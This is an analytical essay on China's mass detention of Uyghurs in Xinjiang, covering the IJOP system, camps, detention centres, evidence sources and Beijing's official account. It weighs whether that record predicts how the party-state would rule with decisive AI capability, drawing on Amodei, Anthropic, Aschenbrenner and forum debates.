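# What Xinjiang and China's Domestic Surveillance Record Suggest About Rule With Advanced AI

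## Xinjiang, the campaign of 2017 and the question about AI

Xinjiang is a region in the far north-west of China. From 2017 the Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government, police and courts it directs) detained roughly a million Uyghurs and other Muslims there, many without trial. Police found some of these people through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that pools data on residents and flags people for investigation. Because software played a part, people who argue about artificial intelligence often cite the campaign as evidence of how Beijing would behave if it had far more powerful AI than anyone else. Others think the record is a poor guide to that.

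### The region and who runs it

Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China's territory, borders eight countries and has nearly 26 million inhabitants. The Uyghurs, who number almost 12 million, speak a Turkic language and are mostly Sunni Muslims. Kazakhs and Kyrgyz are also Turkic and Muslim, and writers on Xinjiang call all these peoples "Turkic Muslims". In the 1953 census, Uyghurs made up over 75 per cent of the population and Han Chinese, the national majority, seven per cent. The shares are now about 45 and 42 per cent. The UN human rights office attributes this change largely to Han migration, which government policy encouraged (OHCHR, 2022).

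Uyghurs live mainly in the southern oases of the Tarim Basin. In *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, the China scholar Timothy Grose describes a sense of belonging tied to the neighbourhood, mosque, shrine and bazaar. The police later treated religious and neighbourly habits of this kind as grounds for suspicion.

The regional party secretary holds the real authority in Xinjiang, although the region is formally autonomous and a Uyghur has chaired its government. *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023), a report for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, traces the chain of command. At each level down to the county, a party body called the Political and Legal Affairs Commission oversees the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. One of its sub-committees directed the camps. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, answers separately to the Central Military Commission,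 which Xi Jinping chairs.

The Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which only coordinates in most of China, does police work itself in Xinjiang, according to *Exposing the Chinese government’s oppression of Xinjiang’s Uyghurs* (2021), a summary in The Strategist by researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, of their own findings. It sends "micro clues" about irregular behaviour to police and neighbourhood committees, and it manages the IJOP, as The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* notes from the same research. The body that flags people also supervises the courts that may later sentence them, so a detainee has nobody independent to appeal to.

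The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps is harder to classify. The central government formed it in 1954 from demobilised soldiers, to farm and guard the frontier. The State Council Information Office's 2014 white paper, *The History and Development of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps*, describes it as one organisation with party, government, military and enterprise roles. In 2013 it had 14 divisions and 2.7 million people, about 12 per cent of Xinjiang's population, on 70,600 square kilometres. It answers both to Beijing and to the region, though an insider interviewed in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps* calls the region's authority nominal. The Corps has its own police, courts and prisons, and Carrdus adds that it supplied land and other resources for the regional government's camps.

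### From the Urumqi riots to the law of 2026

Riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, in July 2009. Carrdus cites an estimate that some 30,000 armed police came in from other provinces afterwards. In October 2013 a car drove into people at Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and in March 2014 attackers struck the railway station in the south-western city of Kunming. Attacks outside Xinjiang killed scores of people in these years, and the government called them terrorism. In May 2014 the government launched the "Strike Hard" campaign, which linked terrorism to religious "extremism" and separatism.

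On 29 August 2016 the party appointed Chen Quanguo, previously party secretary in Tibet, to the same post in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch, an international rights group, dates the sharp escalation from that appointment. At the end of March 2017 the region issued rules on "de-extremification", and mass detention began in April. In the Xinjiang Victims Database's *Two years of being illegally locked up in Xinjiang “education-and-training centers”* (2025), a former detainee recalls that neighbourhood officials found some excuse to call residents in, who then ended up handcuffed in a detention centre. Regional law did not expressly authorise the detention of most people sent to the camps until the authorities amended it in October 2018, a year and a half after mass detention began.

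In December 2019 Shohrat Zakir, the regional chairman, announced that all "trainees" had graduated. Grose accepts that officials closed the camps that year, but OHCHR could not confirm it. On 31 August 2022 OHCHR published its report, which found possible crimes against humanity. Beijing dismissed the report. In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law, which took effect on 1 July. The state news agency's report, Zhang (2026), *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect, bolsters legal basis for ethnic unity*, presents it as the country's fundamental law on ethnic affairs. A month after the law took effect, Human Rights Watch wrote that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were still in prison.

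### Camp, detention centre and prison

The party-state held people in Xinjiang in three kinds of institution with different rules, so calling them all camps, as is common, muddles the evidence.

A political education camp, officially a "vocational skills education and training centre", is an extrajudicial site. The amended 2018 rules let police, prosecutors or courts send people there, but Grose finds that neighbourhood and village committees decided in practice. The government has said that trainees could leave at any time, but none of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to do so, and none had seen a lawyer. They were generally held for two to eighteen months and did not know on arrival how long they would be there.

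A pre-trial detention centre (*kanshousuo*) is a jail for criminal suspects, of a kind found all over China. *A review of pre-trial detention centers in Xinjiang* (2024), from the Xinjiang Victims Database, an online archive of individual cases, describes the normal procedure. Police must deliver a suspect within 24 hours. They then have up to 30 days to ask the procuratorate, the state prosecution service, to approve a formal arrest, and the procuratorate has seven days to answer. A person can therefore spend 37 days inside before anyone outside the police decides whether the arrest is warranted. It then takes weeks or months more for police to recommend charges, prosecutors to draft an indictment and a court to hear the case.

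Courts sentence people to prison for a fixed term. Amnesty International's *Like we were enemies in a war* contrasts this with the camps, whose inmates went through no meaningful legal process, but adds that the prisoners' trials fell short of international standards in several respects.

Between 2017 and 2019 officials moved people among all of these. The Xinjiang Victims Database has documented 792 people whom police held for a prolonged period, typically in a detention centre, before sending them to a camp. Where the length is known, it averaged about 70 days. Lack of camp space may explain part of this, since many counties had no purpose-built camp until 2018. The database's other explanation is that detention centres served as sorting stations, where police decided whether a person's conduct was criminal or merely "unlawful". A leaked list from Ili Prefecture supports this second explanation.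 It names 48 detainees who left a detention centre because prosecutors had decided not to charge them, 37 of whom went on to a camp. Police also moved people from camps to criminal detention. Three siblings in Qaraqash County entered camps in spring 2017 because they had studied in Egypt or sent their children there. Within two months they were in criminal detention, and courts later sentenced them to between 14 and 18 years.

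Buildings also changed category. A huge compound at Dabancheng, near Urumqi, was under construction in early 2018 with the structure of a detention centre, served as a camp later that year, and by 2020 was officially Urumqi No. 3 Detention Center. Associated Press reporters toured it in 2021 and described one section with an estimated 240 cells (Taipei Times, 2021). Officials would not tell them how many people were inside. A camp can therefore close without releasing anyone, and a count of camp inmates omits people whom the same campaign put in the other two institutions.

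### Predictive policing

Predictive policing means using data to pick out people or places for police attention before any crime is known, and it can be done without a computer. By December 2014 local authorities in Xinjiang were reportedly handing out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, which included a big beard on a young or middle-aged man and suddenly giving up alcohol and tobacco. The IJOP applied the same kind of reasoning to far more data. For instance, if the person buying petrol is not the registered owner of the car, the system alerts a nearby official, who investigates and decides whether the mismatch is suspicious. The alert is a flag, meaning a notice that somebody should investigate, not a decision to detain.

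*Xinjiang Year Zero*, a volume of essays, compares the approach with American counter-insurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan, except that Xinjiang had no organised armed insurgency. Police there were looking for "pre-terrorists". A common habit is a poor predictor of a rare crime, as official figures illustrate. According to The Strategist, the Political and Legal Affairs Commission flagged 1,869,310 people between July 2016 and June 2017 for using a file-sharing app called Zapya. The government, which defines terrorism broadly, says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Even if all of them had used Zapya, they would make up 0.7 per cent of the people flagged.

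### What each kind of source can show

No outside body has been able to investigate freely in Xinjiang, so knowledge of the campaign comes from several kinds of partial evidence.

Leaked files show most directly what officials ordered and how they justified individual cases. *Peering into China's Decision-Making*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, uses the dates on one leak, the Xinjiang Papers, to trace the sequence of orders from Xi's speeches in 2014 onwards. But leaks cover only the documents that happened to get out. The Karakax List, a spreadsheet giving reasons for internment, concerns 311 people in a single county. OHCHR judged several of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and based no finding on a leak alone.

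Human Rights Watch obtained a rarer kind of evidence by reverse-engineering the IJOP's phone app between January 2018 and February 2019, taking the program apart to see what tasks it set for its users. It found that the system singled out 36 types of people for data collection. The code shows what the designers wanted officials to ask about, but not how often officials complied or what happened to the people afterwards.

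Satellite images show where and when the authorities built walls, watchtowers and cell blocks. *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims*, a BuzzFeed News investigation whose reporters include a licensed architect, estimates from size and design that several compounds could hold at least 10,000 people each. The images don't establish how many people were held there, and as Dabancheng shows, a camp and a jail can look the same from above.

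Procurement records, the public tenders and contracts of government agencies, can establish what an agency meant to build or buy, but they are weaker evidence of how it was used. In Tacheng, for example, a tender from before the campaign describes a new pre-trial detention centre, but former detainees from Kazakhstan testify that the finished building was used as a camp and that they were held there.

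Official statistics are the only source that covers the whole region, and the government has little reason to exaggerate them. But they leave out what matters most here, since Beijing has never published the number of people it held in camps and its conviction figures do not separate terrorism cases by ethnicity. Figures from different offices also sometimes differ. For 2018, the courts reported 74,300 criminal cases and the procuratorate reported 135,546 prosecutions, perhaps because one case can have several defendants.

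Testimony is the best evidence of what happened inside the facilities, but it comes mostly from people who were released and then managed to leave China. OHCHR interviewed 40 witnesses, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. Sixteen of the 40 were Kazakhs, a far smaller group in Xinjiang than the Uyghurs, so the sample can't be used to estimate rates of detention or abuse. Some testimony comes from the police. Grose quotes an officer from Jiangxi who wrote online that a detention centre built for 1,000 inmates had held 3,695 state-security detainees, plus more than 1,000 women.

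These weaknesses mostly differ from source to source, so agreement between sources matters more than the quality of any single one. A tender, a satellite image and a former inmate's account are unlikely to be wrong about the same building in the same way.

### From past conduct to decisive AI capability

"Decisive AI capability" here means AI so far ahead of any rival's that nobody, at home or abroad, could effectively resist whoever controls it. Nobody has it. Xinjiang is attractive as evidence of what the party-state would do with it because the people detained there could do so little to resist. The leadership also committed money and staff to the campaign and gave up foreign goodwill, which speeches and constitutions don't require.

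Forecasting from this record, though, requires a view about why the campaign happened, because a government's actions depend on both its motives and its limits, and the record shows only the combined result. Suppose the party wanted to remake a population whose religion and loyalties it disliked, and was held back by a shortage of police, the cost of prisons and the prospect of sanctions. Decisive AI capability would then remove the restraints but not the motive, and the repression in Xinjiang would be closer to a minimum than to a forecast. Suppose instead that the party mainly feared attacks and separatism. A state that nobody could resist would have less to fear, and might repress less. It might also do without camps because it could watch people more precisely, in which case fewer detainees would not necessarily mean more freedom.

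Some of this can be checked. If fear drove the campaign, repression should have eased once the government believed the danger had passed. The government has reported no terrorist incident in Xinjiang since 2016. If the campaign was one regional secretary's excess, it is weaker evidence about the leadership than if Xi ordered it. Extending the forecast to Han Chinese in Shanghai, or to people in other countries, requires showing that the campaign reflects how the party-state treats anyone it distrusts, not only Uyghurs.

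## The case that Xinjiang is a preview of AI-empowered rule

People who read Xinjiang as a warning mostly believe that the party-state held back only because it lacked the means, and that advanced AI would supply them. The best-known versions of this argument come from Americans who build or invest in AI and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's paper

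In *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the leading American AI company Anthropic, argues that every autocracy so far has been limited by its need for people to carry out its orders, because there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. He argues that a government with powerful enough AI would not have that problem. He has in mind a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems working together, each at least as capable as a top human expert.

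Four uses of such AI worry Amodei most. Swarms of autonomous armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. A government could use AI to break into the world's computers, interpret everything people write and say, and list those who disagree with it, including some who have never said so. A personal AI assistant that has learned about its user over years could spread propaganda by slowly shaping their opinions. A government could also use AI as a strategic adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", to plan how to seize power with the weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

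Amodei then ranks those who might misuse these tools. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, ahead of democracies with strong AI industries, other undemocratic states with large datacentres, and AI companies. His reason is that China, more than any other country, combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a working high-tech surveillance state. This, he writes, gives the party "hands down the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". He mentions in a parenthesis that the party has already used AI surveillance against the Uyghurs.

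Anthropic's own policy paper, *2028* (2026), relies much more heavily on Xinjiang. It repeats the point about human enforcers and cites the region as the documented case, where facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications enabled "repression at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". It argues that more advanced AI would make the same methods cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. The quoted claim is strong, given that local committees chose who went to the camps. How much of the scale was due to software is a factual question.

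Both documents end with policy recommendations. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and the main remedy for China is to sell it no advanced chips, chip-making tools or datacentres. Anthropic also wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and punish Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American ones, aiming for a lead of 12 to 24 months. These measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Intercept (2026) adds that Abu Dhabi, itself a repressive monarchy, owns part of the company. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily attributed the paper to nerves in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to list AI companies among the dangers.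 These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check its premises separately.

### Aschenbrenner, Weber and the forum debate

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him that April, and he later founded an AI investment fund, according to course notes from Aalborg University. Aschenbrenner argued that a dictator with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could police the country with millions of robots and use near-perfect lie detection to test every citizen for disloyalty. Because the robots would obey one leader completely, there would be "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions".

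Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, so he points to what it has done. It put a million Uyghurs in camps in Xinjiang and crushed Hong Kong's freedoms. It recruits citizens to inform on their neighbours, and police have called in whole families because a child studying or living abroad went to a protest. But Aschenbrenner also thinks that anyone with the power advanced AI would give them would find it hard to resist using it. If so, the party's record matters less, because the danger lies in giving anyone that much power.

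Valentin Weber gives the history of the labour problem in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a February 2025 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation funded mainly by Congress. The East German secret police, the Stasi, could record conversations, but officers then had to listen to the tapes. AI systems can take in data from cameras, phones and purchases at once, sort people into categories and pick out trends. Weber cites the algorithmic controls on Uyghurs' movements as an example of what this makes possible. He is more cautious about the present than Amodei or Aschenbrenner, since he accepts that officials still make most public-security decisions themselves.

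In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had ever justified the assumption that Chinese control of AGI would be worse than American control. ("AGI" is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Replying, Jackson Wagner gave Xi Jinping credit for seeming to believe in equality and in better lives for ordinary people, but weighed this against the repression in Hong Kong, Tibet "and most of all Xinjiang", where the police state seemed to exceed anything the United States had done to its own citizens.

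### The argument as five premises

These writers stress different parts of what is roughly one argument:

1. What the party-state did in Xinjiang shows what it wants.
2. Shortages of labour, money and good data kept it from doing more.
3. Advanced AI would remove those shortages.
4. No court, newspaper or election would stop it.
5. The resulting rule could last indefinitely.

**What the party-state wants.** The campaign shows at least that the authorities were willing to lock up very large numbers of people who had committed no crime. What else it shows is open to dispute. Wagner infers only that Xi is a poor choice to trust with humanity's future. Another commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, JenniferRM, suggests that an AI built to serve the Han alone might kill everyone else on Earth, partly because they believe the Uyghurs are China's only other significant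 ethnic group. Mitchell_Porter replies that several others are about as large. The party-state has run no comparable camps for the Zhuang or the Manchus, so the record is a poor fit for a plan to get rid of all non-Han peoples. It better fits a narrower reading, that the party will break any group whose loyalty it doubts. Proof that regional officials exceeded their orders, or that the leadership lost interest once the attacks stopped, would weaken even the narrower reading.

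Surveillance in China was limited by the labour it required, and Weber's figures give an idea of how much that was. The Stasi had one officer for every 166 East Germans, or one agent for every 6.5 counting informers and part-time spies. About a decade ago, China had some two million uniformed police for just under 1.4 billion people, or about one per 700. To match the Stasi's ratio of officers, it would have needed about 8.4 million secret police, four times its whole uniformed force. Matching the ratio with informers would have taken around 215 million people. Inside Xinjiang, the overcrowding that the officer from Jiangxi described suggests that space ran short too.

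Amodei's version of the limit depends more on conscience than on numbers, and Xinjiang is awkward evidence for it. The party-state found enough police, guards and neighbourhood officials to detain about a million people. If some of them had scruples, that did not prevent the campaign. The case for a real limit is therefore stronger when it rests on cost and staffing. That case would weaken if records showed empty cells and idle police at the height of the campaign, since that would mean officials had already detained everyone they wanted to, and making repression cheaper would not have produced more of it.

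Surveillance and detention are separate jobs. Software that reads messages, listens to calls and compares records would replace much of the labour that the Stasi spent on tapes, but it would not by itself guard a camp or take anyone from their home. This is why robots and drones matter so much to Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Without them, a state with better AI would flag many more people but have about as many guards as before.

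Accuracy is a further difficulty. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, points out that any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold above which police act. A low threshold leads them to punish many harmless people and cause resentment, while a high one leads them to miss real opponents. The article says Chinese authorities have swung between the two, tightening control and then abruptly loosening it. If this continued with much better AI, it would be strong evidence against the premise. However, the dilemma constrains the government only if harming innocent people has consequences for it, and the mass flagging of Zapya users in Xinjiang doesn't suggest that the authorities there worried much about false alarms. Better AI could also reduce both kinds of error. So the threshold problem seems a more serious obstacle to policing Shanghai, where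 resentment would hurt the government more, than to repeating what happened in Xinjiang.

Some of those who think Chinese control would be worse rest their case mainly on China's weaker checks on power. Erich Grunewald, in the same LessWrong discussion, never mentions the Uyghurs, but argues that voters, courts, a free press and non-profit groups can restrain a government or a company in the United States, and that Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to learn of reckless decisions or early accidents. Weber notes that a Chinese citizen won a lawsuit against a zoo over facial recognition and that a law on personal information followed, but that no law effectively constrains state surveillance. Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) says that the Chinese authorities have systematically silenced journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who challenge harms from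 AI.

Mitchell_Porter objects that China has its own checks, because the masses can force the party back on course when a leader becomes an unpopular dictator. A good test would be a case in which public anger made the leadership give up a detention or surveillance programme it wanted to keep. Even a clear case would offer limited comfort if AI let the police find and stop protesters before they gathered. American checks might also fail. The commenter sanyer argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence could override a democracy's institutions too, and Amodei warns that AI needs so few operators that a democratic government might get around its own safeguards. China's lack of checks makes Chinese control worse only to the extent that checks elsewhere would hold.

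The premise that such rule could be permanent does the most to extend the argument from a human-rights disaster to the whole future. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024) observes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely last more than a few decades. Domestic resistance, war, or struggles over succession tend to bring them down. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of 80,000 Hours' work, uses the term for a regime that would last many thousands of years, or for ever.

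AI might remove each of these causes of collapse. Surveillance could make it impossible to organise resistance, and autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. A large military lead would deter or defeat foreign enemies. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both doubt that nuclear weapons would protect those enemies, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry the weapons. Succession might not threaten the regime either, because an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler dies.

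The claim about foreign enemies depends on one country getting far ahead and staying there. Amodei thinks this could happen because each generation of AI helps to design the next, so the leader pulls away. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and by the paper's account, the American lead in AI models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months despite tighter chip controls. If rivals keep catching up like this, nobody will have decisive AI capability for long. That is a strong objection to the idea that one country could dominate the world, but a weaker one to the idea of permanent rule inside China. As Amodei argues, several powers with advanced AI might be unable to conquer one another, yet each could still use it on its own people, who would have none. Proof that rulers cannot make AI systems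 reliably obedient would be a stronger objection to permanent rule, because Aschenbrenner's dictator is safe from coups only while the machines do exactly as they are told.

### Who uses Xinjiang as evidence

Many warnings about Chinese AI offer no argument, from Xinjiang or anything else. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the essay as typical of the industry. *China Derangement Syndrome* collects similar statements, including Andreessen's remark about a "much darker Chinese vision" and a warning from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about an authoritarian future for AI. A participant in *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that nobody seriously challenged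 the claim that China would be worse.

Anthropic's paper, Aschenbrenner and Wagner do better because they cite actual events that others can check. Amodei's essay and Weber's report fall in between, since they mention what happened to the Uyghurs as an illustration, but their conclusions would be much the same without it. Grunewald doesn't use Xinjiang as evidence at all.

Of these claims, only those about what the party-state wants and what held it back depend on the record in Xinjiang. If that record turned out to reveal little about either, Anthropic's argument would lose its main evidence, but Grunewald's would be unaffected. A person can also accept every documented fact about the camps and still doubt that AI would make such rule permanent, or agree with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that it is "a big leap"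 from Chinese parity in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

It is hard to infer carefully from Xinjiang how a state would rule with advanced AI. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, leaves out an attempt at a similar inference. Its author told a commenter that an earlier draft had tried to extrapolate from how China and the United States behave now, including the persecution of the Uyghurs, but that this part was cut because it was getting unwieldy and it was unclear which extrapolations were reasonable.

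## The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government disputes the first premise of the argument about AI, that Beijing's conduct in Xinjiang shows what it wants. Officials say they faced a wave of terrorism, fought it within the law, and retrained people whom extremists had misled. If this account is right, the campaign is weak evidence of how the party-state would treat people it had no reason to fear.

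The Chinese government gave its fullest account in two white papers, its term for formal policy statements. The State Council Information Office's *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (March 2019) describes the attacks and the police response. The same office's *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (August 2019) defends the camps.

### The attacks

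The government says "thousands" of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016 killed large numbers of civilians and hundreds of police officers. The March paper describes about thirty attacks, including some outside the region.

Many of the deadliest attacks came in 2013 and 2014. In April 2013, by the official account, three community workers in Bachu County came upon people making explosives at home. The bomb-makers killed the workers and then attacked officials and police, and 15 people died. Attacks on a police station, government offices and building sites in Shanshan County killed another 24 in June. In October, three people drove a jeep carrying 31 barrels of petrol at the crowd beside Tiananmen Square, killing two and injuring more than 40.

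On 1 March 2014, eight attackers with knives killed 31 people and injured 141 at Kunming railway station. On 30 April, two attackers, one with a knife and the other with a bomb in a suitcase, killed three people and injured 79 at the railway station in Urumqi. On 22 May, five attackers drove two cars into a morning market in Urumqi and set off a bomb, killing 39 people and injuring 94. In July, attackers with knives and axes killed 37 people in Shache County, and two days later three people murdered the 74-year-old imam of the Id Kah mosque in Kashgar.

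This violence was real. The attacks in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi happened in crowded public places, and Chinese and foreign media reported them at the time. For the clashes in rural counties, outsiders depend much more on the police version. They cannot check the figure of "thousands" at all, because the paper lists only some of the incidents. The government also uses the word "terrorist" loosely, applying it to the whole crowd of "thousands" in the 2009 Urumqi riot, in which it says 197 people died.

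On the government's own evidence, the killing had nearly stopped before the camps filled, which is a problem for the official account. The attacks in the March paper killed 41 people in 2013, 121 in 2014, 16 in 2015 and two in 2016. These totals are rough because the paper gives examples and not a full count. The last one it lists was on 28 December 2016, when four attackers drove into the courtyard of the Moyu County government and detonated a homemade bomb. (Moyu is the Chinese name for Karakax, the county that the leaked list of internees comes from.) Mass detention began the following April.

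The government could reply that the "Strike Hard" campaign, which began in May 2014, had reduced the violence. It credits police with breaking up 1,588 violent gangs and seizing 2,052 explosive devices between 2014 and early 2019. That would be a good argument for ordinary police work against people with bombs, but a poor one for the camps. The State Council Information Office nevertheless credited the camps in August 2019 with "nearly three years" free of terrorism. Outsiders can check part of the claim that there have been no attacks since 2016, because a bombing on the scale of the one in Urumqi would be very hard to hide, though a stabbing in a village would not be.

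### The trainees and how they got there

The Chinese government attributes extremism as much to poor schooling and a lack of work as to religion. In its account, preachers turned believers against the state, and did so more easily where people spoke little Chinese, knew little law and had few job prospects. The centres therefore taught Chinese first, then law, then a trade, with "deradicalisation" throughout. The trades included garment-making, car repair, e-commerce and flower arranging.

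The August paper sorts the trainees into three groups. The first took part in terrorist or extremist activities under pressure, or in ways too minor to count as a crime, and came to the centres through the police. The second posed "a real danger" but caused no actual harm, and prosecutors dropped their cases on condition that they confessed, repented and were willing to train. The third had served prison sentences for terrorism or extremism, and courts sent them to the centres because they still seemed dangerous.

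So the government itself says that the centres took in people who had hurt nobody. It also maintains that the only criterion for admission is whether a person "has been convicted of unlawful or criminal acts" involving terrorism or extremism, although by its own description no court had convicted anyone in the first two groups of the conduct that brought them there. The defence has to be that these people were on the way to violence, which depends heavily on what counts as extremism. Under the region's 2017 rules, extremism includes refusing to watch television and undermining birth limits. OHCHR points out that UN documents on the subject deal with *violent* extremism, while Chinese law omits the word "violent". By the March paper's own figures, the authorities punished 30,645 people for "illegal religious activities", more than twice the number they arrested as terrorists, which suggests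 how far this broad definition reached.

Beijing compares the centres to deradicalisation schemes elsewhere. Such schemes exist, and some are compulsory. But the August paper attributes each of its six examples to "some countries" without naming them, so readers can't look up how many people the schemes held, on what evidence, or with what right of appeal.

The centres operated for a year and a half before regional law authorised them, which undermines the government's claim that the programme was lawful. OHCHR found signs that officials later tried to give the earlier detentions a legal basis. A week after the law changed in October 2018, the government published a video about sessions called "twice inform and once announce". At these sessions, officials told detainees and their families what terrorist and extremist acts the detainees had been involved in, and then announced that the state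 would be lenient. Former detainees described a similar process shortly before their release, which included a prison sentence that the authorities apparently then waived.

The government and former detainees contradict each other on how much freedom people had in the camps. The August paper said trainees went home regularly, could ask for leave and were free to write letters. The former detainees whom OHCHR interviewed all remembered guards with guns or batons, and none had gone home even for a visit. About half had occasional calls or visits from a relative, under close watch. The others had no contact with their families, who often did not know where the detainees were. A leaked directive ordered camp staff never to allow escapes.

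The government's own procedure, like the witnesses' accounts, makes it hard to describe attendance at the centres as voluntary schooling. Police or courts decided who went, and those whose consent mattered had to choose between a centre and possible prosecution.

### From denial to graduation

The government's account changed as evidence came out. Human Rights Watch (2020) traces it from denial that the camps existed, to voluntary vocational training, to the suggestion that everyone had "graduated". In August 2018 the government told a UN committee that there were training centres for people who had committed "minor offences". In a white paper a year later, it said that "most" trainees had graduated, though new ones were still arriving. In December 2019 the regional chairman said that all the trainees had graduated. Amnesty International's *Government must show proof that Xinjiang detainees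 have been released* (2019) quotes an official who added that they had found stable work and were living happily.

Beijing has not published a list of graduates and their current addresses that would help settle whether they were freed. Relatives abroad can sometimes learn that one person is home, but they can't establish that everyone is. Officials also moved people from camps to criminal detention, so someone who "graduated" was not necessarily freed.

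China's longest answer is the reply that OHCHR attached to the UN report of August 2022. China Daily's *Fight against Terrorism and Extremism in Xinjiang* (2022) carries the official notice of the reply's publication. The reply runs to 131 pages, against 45 for the UN report, and includes a detailed chronology of extremist activity, according to Macau Daily Times' *China releases report on Xinjiang in response to Bachelet’s assessment*. In the reply, Beijing calls a happy life "the primary human right" and accuses hostile forces in the West of using the Uyghurs to destabilise Xinjiang. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it reasonable to conclude forced labour present in Xinjiang* quotes China as saying that the centres were "learning facilities", that there was no forced labour, and that there had been no "massive violation of rights".

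In March 2021, OHCHR formally asked Beijing for specific information, including official data. It got no formal response, but it did receive a list of thirteen official press conferences and five documentaries. Days after OHCHR's report came out, Xu Guixiang, a spokesman for the regional government, said in China Daily's *Xinjiang hits back over UN assessment* that visitors were welcome but that Xinjiang "won't accept and don't need so-called investigations".

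A visit is much weaker evidence than an investigation. The August white paper reports nearly 1,000 visitors since the end of 2018 and quotes an American magazine writer who toured a centre in Kashgar and concluded that "you can't fake happiness". One of OHCHR's interviewees said that before a foreign delegation came, staff told detainees to say that everything was fine and that they went home every night. Beijing also cites praise from other governments. It is easy to verify that they gave it, but it is evidence about diplomacy more than about the camps.

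Even trivial official figures can be impossible to confirm from outside. In March the government put the number of foreign tourists in Xinjiang in 2018 at 2.4 million, and in August at 2.6 million. Official figures are most useful when they contradict the government's account. The March paper asserts that crime fell "significantly" but gives no figure. *Xinjiang Official Figures Reveal Higher Prisoner Count* notes that the region's prosecutors reported prosecuting 540,826 people between 2017 and early 2022, about one resident in fifty.

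More recent statements focus less on danger. CGTN's *Xinjiang in its most prosperous period ever* (2025), a state broadcaster's release on a white paper for the region's 70th anniversary, says Xinjiang is in the best period of development in its history. But the leadership has not disowned the campaign. Xi called the party's policies in Xinjiang "completely correct" in September 2020, which makes it harder to blame them on a regional official who went too far.

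### Fear of militants abroad

In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (International Security, 2020), Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici offer an explanation of why the authorities turned to mass detention in 2017 if attacks had become rare by 2016. Most explanations cite causes inside China, such as ethnic unrest, policy towards minorities or the arrival of Chen Quanguo. Greitens, Lee and Yazici argue that the leadership's view of foreign militants probably changed as well. Between 2014 and 2016, contact between Uyghurs and jihadist groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East went from a theoretical risk to a real one. Officials also came to think that China's Muslims were easier to recruit than they had assumed. They responded with preventive repression, which means acting against a population before it organises or attacks.

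This would explain the timing, the emphasis on re-education, and the pressure on Uyghurs living abroad. The fear also had some basis. OHCHR accepts that Uyghurs fought in armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria, and that this worried other countries as well as China. It cites a 2017 Reuters report in which Syria put their number at up to 5,000. The Syrian government was at war with those groups and may have exaggerated, but even 5,000 would be only about one Uyghur in 2,400.

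The theory fits some grounds for internment, such as foreign connections or an unused passport application, better than others, such as having too many children. It also explains the leadership's fear, but it does not show that the fear was reasonable, let alone that it justified the camps.

What the leaders feared matters for a forecast. Fear that a population is susceptible to dangerous ideas is much harder to dispel than fear of bombs, because leaders can treat every quiet year as proof that prevention works. In March 2019, more than two years after the last attack it lists, the State Council Information Office still called the situation "severe and complex". Decisive AI capability might make the party-state safe from foreign militants but leave it still worried about what people in Kashgar believe, and it would give the party-state far better means of finding out.

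### Cameras, and AI under human control

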